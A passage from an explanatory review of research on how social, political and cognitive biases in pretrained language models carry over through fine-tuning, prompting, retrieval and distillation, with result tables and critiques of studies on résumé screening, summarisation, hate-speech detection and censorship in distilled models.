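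In the toxicity task, though, their deletions worked only without pretraining, as in the original study. One likely reason for the difference is that removing gendered words from a biography leaves little to trigger the base model's associations, while a comment that contains "gay" still triggers them.

### When a correction upstream does carry over

*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* had reached a more hopeful conclusion, also with RoBERTa. The researchers reduced bias while fine-tuning the model on one dataset, then replaced the classification head and fine-tuned the model normally on a second. To reduce bias in the hate speech task, they penalised the model when its prediction depended heavily on a group word such as "Muslim".

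The two datasets came from Gab, a social network, and Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. The experiment tested the final classifiers on about 77,000 template sentences. The fairness score is the sum of the differences between each group word's false positive rate and the overall rate, so a lower score is fairer.

| Training | Gab, then more Gab | Stormfront, then Gab | Gab, then Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|
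| Final dataset only, no correction | 21.5 | 20.0 | 11.5 |
| Both datasets, no correction | 17.7 | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| Both datasets, correction in the first | 10.0 | 12.2 | 6.9 |
| Final dataset only, with correction | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 |

Extra training reduced bias even without a correction, so the fair comparison is between the two middle rows. When both rounds used Gab posts, the correction lowered the total from 17.7 to 10.0, far more than the variation between runs. When the rounds used different datasets, the improvement was under 2 points and results varied by up to about 3 points between runs, which is weak evidence that the correction carried over.

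The evidence from tweets is better. Classifiers often flag harmless posts in African American English as toxic. Accuracy on such posts was 79.0% after two rounds of ordinary training and 81.2% when the first round included a correction for this bias. Applying the same correction in the final training instead gave 77.5%, so in this case it worked better in the first round.

The researchers also tested transfer between two different tasks. They trained the model first to predict occupations from biographies, then to work out which person a pronoun refers to. The gap in performance between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences was 8.0 points without the first round of training, 10.5 with it, and 9.3 when that round included a bias correction. The correction therefore removed about half of the increase.

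These results differ from those of Steed and colleagues mostly because the corrections differ. SentDebias edits the word embeddings, so the other layers can still infer gender from context. The hate-speech correction trained the whole model to stop relying on group words, in a task almost identical to the final one. It also left the model with little initial tendency to regain that reliance during further training. A maker who wants a correction to survive in other people's products therefore probably has to train against the specific behaviour those products would show, which is difficult for a general-purpose model with thousands of uses. In the hate-speech tests, correcting the final classifier directly still worked much better.

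### Does the upstream score measure the right thing?

A weak link between upstream and downstream bias can also come from a poor measure of upstream bias. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) tested the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), then the most common such measure. WEAT applies to an older kind of embedding that gives each word the same list of numbers in every sentence. It calculates, for example, how much closer male words are to career words than to family words, and compares the result with the same calculation for female words.

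The researchers raised and lowered the bias in embeddings by changing the training text or by editing the embeddings afterwards. They then trained hundreds of models for pronoun resolution in English and hate-speech detection in English and Spanish. WEAT correlated positively and moderately with downstream bias only for pronoun resolution with word2vec embeddings. They found no reliable relationship elsewhere, and some of the correlations were negative.

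The researchers kept the embeddings frozen while they trained each application, so fine-tuning can't have overwritten the bias that WEAT had measured in them.

The choice of embeddings did affect the applications, and in one case it reversed the direction of a bias. The English hate-speech detector's precision (the share of flagged posts that really were hate speech) was 10 points higher for posts targeting men than for posts targeting women when it used fastText embeddings, but 4 points lower when it used word2vec. WEAT did not reliably predict such differences.

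Later work found that the correlation depends heavily on the words or dataset used for testing. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with words taken from the application tests themselves. The correlation became moderate to high for pronoun resolution but stayed near zero for hate speech. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) examined an upstream measure that had correlated strongly with downstream bias when researchers calculated both on the same dataset. When the upstream measure was recalculated on a different dataset, it explained only 2.5% of the variation. Bias can therefore transfer even when the measured correlation is low, and a high correlation can depend on using the same test data for both measurements.

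### Names and nationalities in summaries

A base model's associations have much more room to appear in a summary than in a label. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, collected Wikipedia introductions for over 9,000 people of 15 nationalities and swapped the names. In one, they changed the French sprinter Antoine Richard's name to "Naoki Tsukahara" and left everything else the same, including the statement that he was from France. A fine-tuned summariser wrote that Tsukahara was born in Tokyo to a Japanese father and a French mother.

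The researchers fine-tuned two base models, BART and PEGASUS, on XSum, a dataset of news articles with one-sentence summaries. The upstream measure was how often each model, before fine-tuning, completed "[Name] is a citizen of ..." with the person's real country. The downstream measure was how often a summary gave the nationality of the person whose name had been inserted into the article, instead of the nationality stated there.

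| Origin of the name | BART: country guessed from name | BART: wrong summaries | PEGASUS: country guessed from name | PEGASUS: wrong summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 14.3% | 2.8% | 12.3% | 0.6% |
| Europe | 54.5% | 13.1% | 18.5% | 1.4% |
| Asia | 71.2% | 27.1% | 44.0% | 4.6% |
| Africa | 35.3% | 3.7% | 15.7% | 1.6% |

Across countries, the rank correlation between the two measures was about 0.8 for both models. But BART got Asian names wrong six times as often as PEGASUS, which mostly copies phrases from the article and so has fewer chances to make something up.

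Fine-tuning BART on cleaner news datasets from CNN and the Daily Mail, or from the New York Times, reduced the error rates to a few percent. The correlations rose to 0.91 and 0.94. Much less of the bias reached the fine-tuned models, but the same countries still had the most errors.

The error rate also depended on the training method. Training only small added layers, called adapters, cut the overall rate from 12.9% to 6.7% with little loss of summary quality. Training only the last layer cut it to 4.6% but made the summaries closer to copies of the article. The same nationalities were still affected most under both methods. Both methods keep more of the base model than full fine-tuning does, yet less of its bias reaches the output, so bias transfer doesn't depend only on how much the weights change. Full fine-tuning on XSum, a noisy dataset, may have taught BART to add details that aren't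 in the article, and those details would then have come from the base model.

Ladhak and colleagues provide less direct evidence for transfer than they would have by changing the association in a base model and measuring the effect. Some of the association could come from the news articles used for fine-tuning, which also link names with countries. But the same ranking appeared after fine-tuning on three different news datasets, which makes the base model the more likely source. Memorised Wikipedia pages are also an unlikely explanation, because names from outside Wikipedia produced a similar pattern, with error rates of 32% for Vietnamese names and 2% for French ones.

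### Political text and classifiers

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued RoBERTa's pretraining on left-wing, centrist or right-wing text from American news outlets or from Reddit, after filtering out likely hate speech. They then fine-tuned the left- and right-wing versions in the same way to detect hate speech and misinformation.

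The study measured political leaning with the political compass test, which has 62 statements and gives social and economic scores from −10 to 10. Training on left-wing Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03, a large shift in the liberal direction. Most of the other shifts were small, and training for longer on more partisan text did not push the model to the extremes.

In the main hate-speech test, the four partisan classifiers had almost the same overall accuracy, between 88.3% and 88.8%, but they differed more on particular groups. For hate speech against Black people, the two left-wing versions scored 89.9 and 89.8, and the two right-wing versions scored 88.8 and 88.0. For hate speech against white people, the left-wing versions scored 86.2 and 85.1, and the right-wing versions scored 86.4 and 86.9.

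Feng and colleagues conclude that right-leaning models tend to be better at detecting hate speech against dominant groups such as men and white people. Their results for hate speech against men don't consistently support this. Of the four versions, the one trained on right-wing news scored highest (86.9) and the one trained on right-wing Reddit scored lowest (83.7).

The overall effect was larger for misinformation detection, where accuracy was 88.8% for the original RoBERTa and 86.0% for the right-wing Reddit version. The left-wing versions detected more of the false claims from right-wing outlets and fewer of those from left-wing ones, and the right-wing versions showed the opposite pattern.

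A political leaning in the pretraining text can therefore persist after fine-tuning on tens of thousands of labelled examples, even in a classifier that returns only two labels. But most of the differences are a point or two, which is small compared with the six-point shift in the model's social score. On a platform with millions of posts a day, a one-point difference would still affect many people.

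Feng and colleagues also combined the partisan classifiers, which raised accuracy at detecting misinformation to 90.9%, higher than the best single classifier's. They attribute the improvement to the variety of perspectives. They may be right, but combining several similar classifiers usually improves accuracy too, and they did not compare the result with a combination of politically similar models.

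### Swapping instruction datasets

The experiments described so far used models that fill in blanks or summarise. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied instruction tuning. They measured 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement known from psychology. For instance, they asked a model what share of a budget to allocate, then asked again after mentioning 74%. If the irrelevant number raises the answer, the model shows anchoring bias. Each bias has a score from −1 to 1, where 0 means no systematic effect and a negative score means the opposite of the usual human error.

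The experiments used two pretrained models with public training data: OLMo-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Google's T5-11B. Their makers had tuned them on different instruction datasets, OLMo on Tulu-2 and T5 on Flan. The tuned models had clearly different biases. On one test of whether a model judges an argument by its believability rather than its logic, tuned OLMo scored −0.32 and tuned T5 scored 0.50.

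The researchers first checked how much of this could be due to chance. A starting number called a seed determines the random choices in fine-tuning, such as the order of the examples. They fine-tuned each model on its own dataset three times, changing only the seed. Some scores varied a lot, such as OLMo's negativity bias, which was −0.03, −0.68 and 0.10 in the three runs. Averages over the seeds were more stable, but their correlations with the scores of the original tuned models were only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

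Then they swapped the datasets, tuning OLMo on Flan and T5 on Tulu-2, again with three seeds each. If biases come from the instruction data, models tuned on the same dataset should resemble each other. If they come from pretraining, each model should keep its own pattern. Here are the average scores for five of the biases:

| Bias | OLMo + Tulu-2 | OLMo + Flan | T5 + Tulu-2 | T5 + Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
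| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias (valid arguments) | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Negativity bias | −0.20 | 0.28 | −0.19 | 0.09 |
| In-group bias | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Stereotyping | 0.00 | 0.02 | −0.01 | −0.06 |

The framing effect, in which the wording of a choice changes the answer, depends almost entirely on the pretrained model. Negativity bias seems to depend on the instruction data, though it varied so much between seeds that this could be chance. In-group bias depends on neither the pretrained model nor the instruction data.

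To judge the whole pattern, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a point and measured how well the points grouped. They used the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when points are close to their own group and far from the other. Grouping by pretrained model gave 0.104, by instruction dataset 0.028, and at random 0.014. An algorithm that divided the models into two groups without information about their training also gave 0.104. When the researchers used individual test scenarios instead of averages, the algorithm sorted all but two of the models by pretrained model.

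So pretraining mattered more than instruction data, and a permutation test suggests this result is unlikely to be due to chance. But the silhouette score of 0.104 is low, and models with different pretraining were on average only 12% further apart than models with the same pretraining (distances of 1.33 and 1.18). The paper's conclusion that instruction tuning makes only minor adjustments is too strong, since models with the same pretraining still differed from each other nearly as much as models with different pretraining.

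OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as pretraining text, so the experiment can't show that the text is responsible. To save money, the researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, and they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. These shortcuts may have made the base model look more influential than it would be after full training. For example, Google's fully tuned T5 had a status-quo bias of 0.86, while the researchers' versions averaged 0.19.

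Itzhak and colleagues partly answered this objection by testing six models that other groups had fully fine-tuned from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. These models also grouped by the pretrained model they came from.

Most of the 32 biases are errors of reasoning rather than views about people or places. Stereotyping is the bias closest to the concerns about hiring tools, but it was near zero in all four combinations, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether it transfers.

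### Newer open-weight models

In studies of newer models, pretrained biases usually survive ordinary post-training. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) compared pretrained and post-trained versions of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters each. It used activation patching, in which researchers copy internal values from one run of a model into another to find which ones cause a behaviour. The same layers and token positions produced the biases before and after post-training. Patching between the two versions also suggested that post-training had preserved the pretrained model's internal representations of bias. Stereotypes became modestly stronger in some cases and weaker in others.

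*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) trained a set of weight changes to reduce bias in pretrained Llama and Mistral models, then applied the same changes to their instruction-tuned versions. Bias fell strongly in those versions too, with almost no loss of performance on other tasks. The paper concludes that debiasing a base model once would be enough for its derivatives. It also concludes that ordinary fine-tuning cannot modify these biases, but the result shows only that this instruction tuning left the relevant features mostly in place. Other training data could have changed them.

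Fine-tuning on targeted data can reduce a base model's bias. *Bioalignment* (2026) measured whether models prefer synthetic or biological technology, with negative scores indicating a preference for synthetic. Fine-tuning on text about technology inspired by nature moved a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from −0.141 to −0.009, close to neutral. A Qwen model of the same size moved only from −0.111 to −0.057, so how much of the original preference remained depended on the base model.

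*Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations* (2025) fine-tuned two Llama 3 models and a DeepSeek model on examples designed to counter social bias. All three models improved in all seven categories tested, with the largest gains in age, profession and ability. It's less clear how well these gains would hold on other kinds of question, or after another developer fine-tunes the model again.

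These models are all small by the standards of late 2026, and a company that fine-tunes a much larger one could get different results.

### Which kinds of task let the base model's bias through

The best explanation for the conflicting results is that the fine-tuning data covered the association in question in some experiments but not in others. The biographies directly taught RoBERTa which kinds of people have which jobs, so its pretrained associations hardly mattered. The scrubbed Wikipedia comments taught it nothing about the word "gay", so the pretrained association stayed. Likewise, instruction datasets are mostly not about framing effects, and news summaries don't mainly train a model to guess nationality. Fine-tuning did change a model's leaning when researchers chose the data for that purpose.

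The form of the output also affects whether a base model's biases and gaps carry over, but less consistently. BART could invent a birthplace because it generated text freely, while PEGASUS made far fewer such errors because it mostly copied from its input. But the partisan hate-speech detectors show that a political leaning can affect even a yes-or-no label.

The evidence on the amount of training data is thinner, because none of these experiments varied it while keeping everything else the same. Feng and colleagues found a larger effect on overall accuracy in misinformation detection, with about 21,000 training examples, than in their main hate-speech test, with about 77,000, but the tasks also differ in many other ways. There are theoretical reasons to expect more data to overwrite more of the base model. *From Global to Local* (2025), a study of CLIP models, which match images with text,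 proves that different models eventually converge to the same representations when developers adapt them to the same language model, though this may take longer than a developer is willing to train. It also finds no reliable relationship between bias before and after adaptation.

The number of examples about a group probably matters more than the total number. The recruitment company has 50,000 past applications, which is plenty to teach a model how the company treats men and women. If only 20 of them mention a Nigerian university, how the tool rates Nigerian degrees will probably still depend mostly on the base model.

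## Experiments that adapt a model by prompting or use it for retrieval

Fine-tuning can overwrite a base model's associations, but prompting and retrieval only add text to its input and don't change its weights. Any change in behaviour must therefore come from that text, and if the recruitment company removes an instruction from its prompt, the old behaviour returns. Experiments on prompting and retrieval are easier to interpret in one respect, because researchers don't have to separate the base model's influence from that of new training data.

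### Apple's tests of prompted models

In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested the bias transfer hypothesis on four open-weight models: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Mistral 7B and Falcon 40B. They mostly used the instruction-tuned versions. The main task was to work out whom a pronoun refers to in 3,160 sentences from the WinoBias dataset, which covers 40 occupations, half dominated by men in the United States and half by women. Half the sentences have only one possible reading, and the rest are ambiguous.

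In the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse how her day was", "her" could refer to either person. To measure bias before adaptation, the researchers had the model continue a text and recorded which occupation it favoured. They then gave it the same sentence as a multiple-choice question, with the doctor, the nurse and "Unknown" as options in random order. In a third version, they put three solved examples before the question.

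The bias score for an occupation is how often the model picks it when the pronoun is male, minus how often it does so when the pronoun is female. For example, if the model picks the nurse in 30% of sentences with "his" and 80% with "her", the score for nurses is −50 points. The overall score averages the absolute values of these scores, so opposite biases don't cancel out.

| Model | Bias before adaptation | Question only | Question with three examples | Correlation, before and question only |
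|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36.9 | 27.8 | 25.7 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3 70B | 22.0 | 9.9 | 11.2 | 0.94 |
| Falcon 40B | 29.5 | 28.2 | 27.1 | 0.97 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.1 | 27.8 | 29.2 | 0.98 |

The paper prints identical question-only results for Llama 8B and Mistral on all eight of its measures, which is probably a copying error.

Most of the improvement came from sentences with a clear answer. Llama 8B's bias on these fell from 27.7 to 7.3 with the question alone, but on ambiguous sentences it rose slightly, from 46.0 to 48.7. Falcon showed the same pattern. Only Llama 70B's bias fell much on ambiguous sentences, from 38.4 to 17.1. The multiple-choice format seems to have helped the smaller models read the sentence correctly, but they still relied on stereotypes when the sentence didn't make the answer clear.

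The hypothesis is about pretraining, so the researchers also tested the pretrained versions of Mistral and Falcon. Their biases correlated with those of the instruction-tuned versions at 0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon. Mistral's average bias fell from 40.9 to 34.1 after instruction tuning, while Falcon's barely changed. Prompting the pretrained versions directly gave correlations of at least 0.96.

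Next, they varied the examples in Llama 8B's prompt, using between 20 and 100 that followed stereotypes, contradicted them or did neither. The correlation never fell below 0.90. Asking the model to reason step by step before answering gave a correlation of 0.98 and an average bias of 34.4. The paper calls this an improvement in fairness, but it reports a lower average bias, 27.8, without the reasoning.

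Llama 8B was also tested for other kinds of bias with questions from BBQ, a benchmark about social groups. In one, a well-dressed friend and a casually dressed friend come to a party, the well-dressed one plays loud music all night, and the model has to say who was rude. A group's score is the share of the model's selections of that group that were answers to unflattering questions, so 0.5 is neutral. With no examples in the prompt, the correlation between scores before and after adaptation was 0.99 for socio-economic status, 0.98 for age, 0.81 for physical appearance, 0.69 for religion, 0.47 for sexual orientation and 0.42 for nationality.

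Much of the same team had reported the pronoun results earlier, in *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2024), and had also tried to lower and raise bias through prompts. Asking Llama 8B to promote gender equality lowered its average bias from 27.8 to 25.8, and asking it to embrace misogyny raised it to 32.8. The correlation stayed at 0.92 or above across all four models and both kinds of instruction.

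### How much the correlations show

Each correlation comes from a single model. The pronoun test covers 40 occupations over five runs, but the scores before adaptation don't vary between runs, so the number of independent data points is closer to 40 than 200. A correlation of 0.98 shows that Llama 8B associates the same occupations with men before and after prompting, but not that a company would get a fairer tool by choosing a less biased base model.

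Neither paper reports a transfer slope. Llama 70B's bias fell by more than half and its correlation was 0.94, so its slope across occupations was probably about 0.45. With 100 counter-stereotypical examples, weighted towards the occupations with the worst bias, Llama 8B's average bias fell from 27.8 to 15.1, and its correlation was still above 0.90.

A slope across models would be more useful to a company choosing between them. A line relating the four models' averages before adaptation to their averages with three examples has a slope of about 1.1, but the slope is −0.1 without Llama 70B. Four models are too few to settle the question.

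The design also raises the correlations. The same sentences and occupations appear before and after adaptation, so the test partly measures whether a model answers the same question consistently. Reusing them avoids the mismatched tests that confused earlier research, but it leaves open whether a bias in pronoun sentences predicts a bias in CV scores. Choosing occupations dominated by one gender also raises the correlation, because the points form two groups on opposite sides of zero.

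The correlation for age is even weaker evidence, because it rests on only two groups, old and not old, and any two tight clusters of points lie close to a straight line. It shows little more than that the model's bias had the same direction both times. Sivakumar and colleagues also reported only the categories with statistically significant correlations, so their list omits any category where the link was too weak to detect.

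They state that they make no causal claim. But a neutral instruction to choose the right option contains no information about nurses, so the model's stereotype about nurses must come from its weights. It is therefore hard to dispute that bias can survive prompting, though how much survives depends on the model and the prompt.

### Prompts meant to reduce bias

Sivakumar and colleagues tried several ways to reduce bias. The simplest was to instruct the model to avoid stereotypes. They also had the model explain, reconsider or revise its answer, which changed average bias by less than 4 points in every model and sometimes increased it. In a more elaborate method, they replaced the gendered words with neutral placeholders, got an answer, and then asked again with the original words. Their own method puts a reversed stereotype before the question, such as a statement that all or most people in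 a male-dominated job are women.

| Prompt | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Falcon 40B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 27.8 | 9.9 | 28.2 | 27.8 |
| Fairness instruction | 25.8 | 11.8 | 29.7 | 27.1 |
| Neutral placeholders | 5.7 | 6.0 | 18.0 | 16.4 |
| Reversed stereotype, "most" | 9.3 | 18.1 | 12.3 | 19.9 |
| Reversed stereotype, "all" | 18.1 | 29.0 | 15.5 | 15.9 |

Placeholders cut average bias by between 36% and 80% in all four models, so the paper's conclusion that no method consistently stops bias transfer is too pessimistic about them. The paper bases that conclusion on the correlation, which stayed high in some models under each method, but a job applicant benefits from a smaller bias even if the occupations keep their order. However, placeholders also reduced Llama 8B's accuracy on BBQ questions, from 77% to 59% for physical appearance and from 81% to 75% for religion.

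Reversed stereotypes are riskier. In the "all" version, Llama 70B, the most capable of the four models, followed the instruction so closely that its bias nearly tripled and reversed direction, with a correlation of −0.80.

Open weights also let researchers intervene inside the model. The team identified Mistral's most biased attention heads, the components that determine which other words the model draws on when processing each word. Replacing the outputs of the ten most biased heads with their average values lowered bias before prompting from 34.1 to 27.0 and improved accuracy.

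### Prompted models as recruiters

*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) used a test closer to the recruitment company's tool than pronoun puzzles are. It tested six open-weight models on job advertisements with inclusive wording and with wording that subtly excludes some groups. The exclusionary wording alone lowered the models' scores by 0.73 points on a ten-point scale. When the models answered as job seekers, Black personas had the lowest scores under this wording, while differences between men and women of the same race were at most 0.16 points. A company might be able to reduce such a gap by rewriting the advertisement, without changing the model.

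### Embedding models and which applicants a recruiter sees

With thousands of applicants, a company may not want a language model to read every CV in full alongside every job. It can use an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity between a résumé r and a job description d is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

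sim(r, d) = (r · d) / (|r| |d|)

The system calculates this score for every résumé and sorts the résumés by it. Suppose a recruiter reads the top 100 of 1,000, and the hundredth scores 0.812. If changing only the name lowers a résumé's score from 0.813 to 0.810, the recruiter never sees that résumé and so can't correct for the change, however fair-minded they are.

Developers make many embedding models by fine-tuning an open-weight language model to move the vectors of matching texts closer together and those of non-matching texts farther apart. Companies then use these embedding models without further training.

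Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three retrieval models, all descended from Mistral-7B-v0.1. They put first names associated with Black or White men and women on 554 real résumés, used the models to rank the résumés against 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and selected the top 10% for each job. White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of tests, male names in 51.9%, and female names in 11.1%. White men's names had an advantage over Black men's in every test.

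Small skews could have such large effects because the scores were close together. Résumés from the right occupation scored on average only 0.0437 higher than résumés from the wrong one.

But the racial result depended on how common the names were. In the main test, the White names appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black names in a large body of web text, roughly in line with the US population. When Wilson and Caliskan chose equally common names instead, Black names had the advantage in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. The models may therefore have been reacting largely to unfamiliar names. If so, applicants with rare names would still be at a disadvantage, but the cause would be poor coverage in the training text more than hostile associations.

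The study is weak evidence about inheritance, because it didn't measure bias in Mistral itself or include models with a different parent. The three models' results also differed, as only one ever favoured Black names in the main test and only one ever favoured female names, so the later fine-tuning probably mattered too.

Kong (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval*, gives another reason for caution about name tests. In ColBERTv2, an open retrieval model, swapping one name for another changed a profile's score by 11.4% on average. Substituting an invented string changed it by 13.7%, and changing a number changed it by 1.5%. The effect of a name swap may therefore come from the change in letters rather than from bias against a group. To show such bias, an audit must find that the group's names consistently score lower than equally unfamiliar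 alternatives. Kong used only five pairs of substitutions in each comparison, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Signaling gender through grammar avoids some of the problems with using names. Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*, created artificial freelancer profiles at Malt, a French freelance marketplace. They made a second version of each of 669 profiles, changing only the gendered wording, then ranked both versions against project descriptions using 11 open-weight embedding models.

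In English and Dutch, changing the gender moved a profile by less than half a place on average. In French, Spanish and German, it moved profiles by about 80 to 525 places. Most of these shifts were far down the list, but the top ten changed too. When at least one version of a French profile made the top ten with the mid-sized E5 model, both did only 20% of the time, and the model nearly always ranked the masculine version higher. With Alibaba's Qwen3 Embedding, both versions made the top ten in 83% of such cases in French and 72% in German, and the masculine version had a moderate advantage.

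A company that tested these models only in English would have found almost nothing wrong. Arctic Embed v2 was the best at finding relevant profiles and had little overall preference for either gender, so a company wouldn't necessarily have to accept worse search results to avoid the problem. But its rankings still weren't stable. In Spanish, when at least one version of a profile made the top ten, both did only 53% of the time.

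### Whether retrieved documents correct the model

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a language model uses retrieved documents to write its answer, a bias can come from the language model, the embedding model or the documents.

Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, varied the documents. They asked 16 models BBQ questions such as which of two latecomers, a man and a woman, was the secretary, when the text doesn't say. The correct answer is "unknown". The bias score is the percentage of stereotypical answers minus the percentage of counter-stereotypical ones. Each model answered without retrieval, then with ten documents from a stereotypical, mixed or counter-stereotypical collection. Here are the gender scores for five of the models:

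| Model | No retrieval | Stereotypical | Mixed | Counter-stereotypical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B (pretrained) | 28.3 | 39.8 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 10.0 | 24.0 | 15.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | −0.5 | 12.2 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 5.7 | 14.7 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | −2.8 | 6.3 | 0.7 | −10.5 |

Stereotypical documents raised gender bias in all 16 models, including the large Qwen model, which showed almost none without retrieval. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the documents are the main influence, but their scores show that the base model still matters, because models that were more biased without retrieval generally stayed more biased with the documents. The documents added about 8 points on average, with increases ranging from 0.2 to 14. A line predicting the 16 models' scores with stereotypical documents from their scores without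 retrieval has a transfer slope of 1.08 and a constant of about 8. With counter-stereotypical documents, the slope was 0.62, so those documents somewhat reduced the differences between models. Several of the 16 are versions of the same model, so these slopes are less certain than they would be with 16 unrelated models.

Each document was a single sentence, such as a claim that women can't drive, and most came from bias datasets. A recruitment company's descriptions of foreign degrees would probably have a much smaller effect. Retrieved documents also had much less influence when the question contained the evidence needed to answer it.

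Prompt-based remedies worked less reliably when models were also given biased documents. A two-step placeholder method, similar to the one that did best in Apple's tests, cut the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 10.0 to 0.7 without retrieval, but only from 24.0 to 23.0 with stereotypical documents. With those documents, the method made two other Qwen models worse, though it still worked on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. All four models tested improved when another model first wrote a neutral summary of the documents. This lowered the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score to 18.3, still well above the 10.0 it scored without retrieval.

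In *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) varied the embedding model instead. One test asked for a famous singer, athlete or writer, so either a man or a woman could be a correct answer. Another asked the system to choose between a liberal and a conservative statement. Scores run from −1 (always male, or always liberal) to 1 (always female, or always conservative). They tested six open-weight models: three Llama models, two of Google's Gemma models and Mistral 7B.

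Adding an ordinary embedding model barely changed the gender scores, which were between −0.51 and −0.67 without retrieval and between −0.51 and −0.66 with it. The political scores changed more:

| Model | Politics, no retrieval | Politics, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.85 | −0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.89 | −0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.81 | −0.47 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.14 | −0.25 |
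| Gemma 2 27B | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.81 | −0.52 |

The retrieved documents leaned liberal, with a score of −0.43. They moved the strongly liberal models towards the centre and Gemma 9B away from it. The six pairs of scores have a correlation of 0.96, but the line fitted to them has a slope of only 0.48, so retrieval removed about half of the difference between the base models. The slope depends heavily on the two Gemma models, because the other four had similar scores to begin with.

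Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned embedding models to favour different groups and measured how the whole system responded. They describe the result as

R = sE + L + ε

where R is the system's bias, E the embedding model's, L the language model's own bias without retrieval, and ε whatever is left over. The number s is a transfer slope for the embedding model. The system's bias rose in a straight line as E rose, steeply for gender and less so for politics. The equation is less convincing about the language model, because it carries L over in full. For the political scores, ε then has to absorb the halving.

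Since the language models favoured men, a neutral search didn't balance the answers. The embedding model had to favour women, with a score of about 0.32 for the largest Llama. If every document is about either a man or a woman, that score means roughly 66% of the documents the search returns are about women. An embedding model with 109 million parameters could offset the gender bias of a language model with 405 billion, with little loss in search quality.

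On politics, the embedding model needed a lean of 0.04 to balance the largest Llama, 0.40 for the smallest and 0.53 for Mistral. Some other models responded too weakly for any embedding model to balance them. A company that tunes its search to correct one base model's bias would therefore have to measure and tune again after switching to another.

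## Experiments that train one model on another model's answers

In distillation, a skew can reach the student only through the teacher's outputs. If the large model that scores CVs for the recruitment company marks down foreign diplomas, a small model trained on those scores will probably learn to do so too. This skew is passed on through overt content, and the company could find it by comparing the teacher's scores on pairs of CVs that differ only in whether the diploma is foreign.

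Now suppose the teacher writes only worked solutions to accounting exercises, which mention no applicants or diplomas. If a student trained on those solutions still marks down foreign diplomas, nobody would discover the transfer by reading the training data.

### Censored answers in the training data

Political censorship is a convenient test of whether one model passes overt content to another, because refusals and official slogans are easy to count. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, it also released six smaller models trained on about 800,000 examples from R1. Four started from Alibaba's Qwen models and two from Meta's Llama models.

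Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored, on subjects such as Taiwan and the Tiananmen Square protests. They left out any prompt that one of three other models flagged as harmful, so that ordinary safety refusals wouldn't count. R1's own censorship rate on the prompts is therefore 100% by design. Its students censored almost none of them:

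| Student | Censored answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.26% |
| Qwen 7B | 0.29% |
| Qwen 14B | 0.29% |
| Qwen 32B | 0.30% |
| Llama 8B | 0.25% |
| Llama 70B | 0.15% |

Even the highest rate amounts to only about 30 of the 10,030 prompts. Students built on Qwen models censored 0.28% of prompts on average, and students built on Llama models censored 0.20%, so the base model made almost no difference on this measure. The gap should have been far larger if the Qwen models had contributed censorship of their own.

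But this measure counts only refusals and template-like answers, such as a declaration that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times. A student model that reasoned at length about Tiananmen but left out the killings would count as uncensored. R1's most recognisable form of censorship didn't transfer, but the students' answers could still have been slanted or incomplete.

Few answers were censored, and most of those were about the Tiananmen massacre. In one, the student introduced itself as DeepSeek-R1 and then refused to answer. Naseh and colleagues think some censored answers may have been among the 800,000 training examples, but they didn't establish this.

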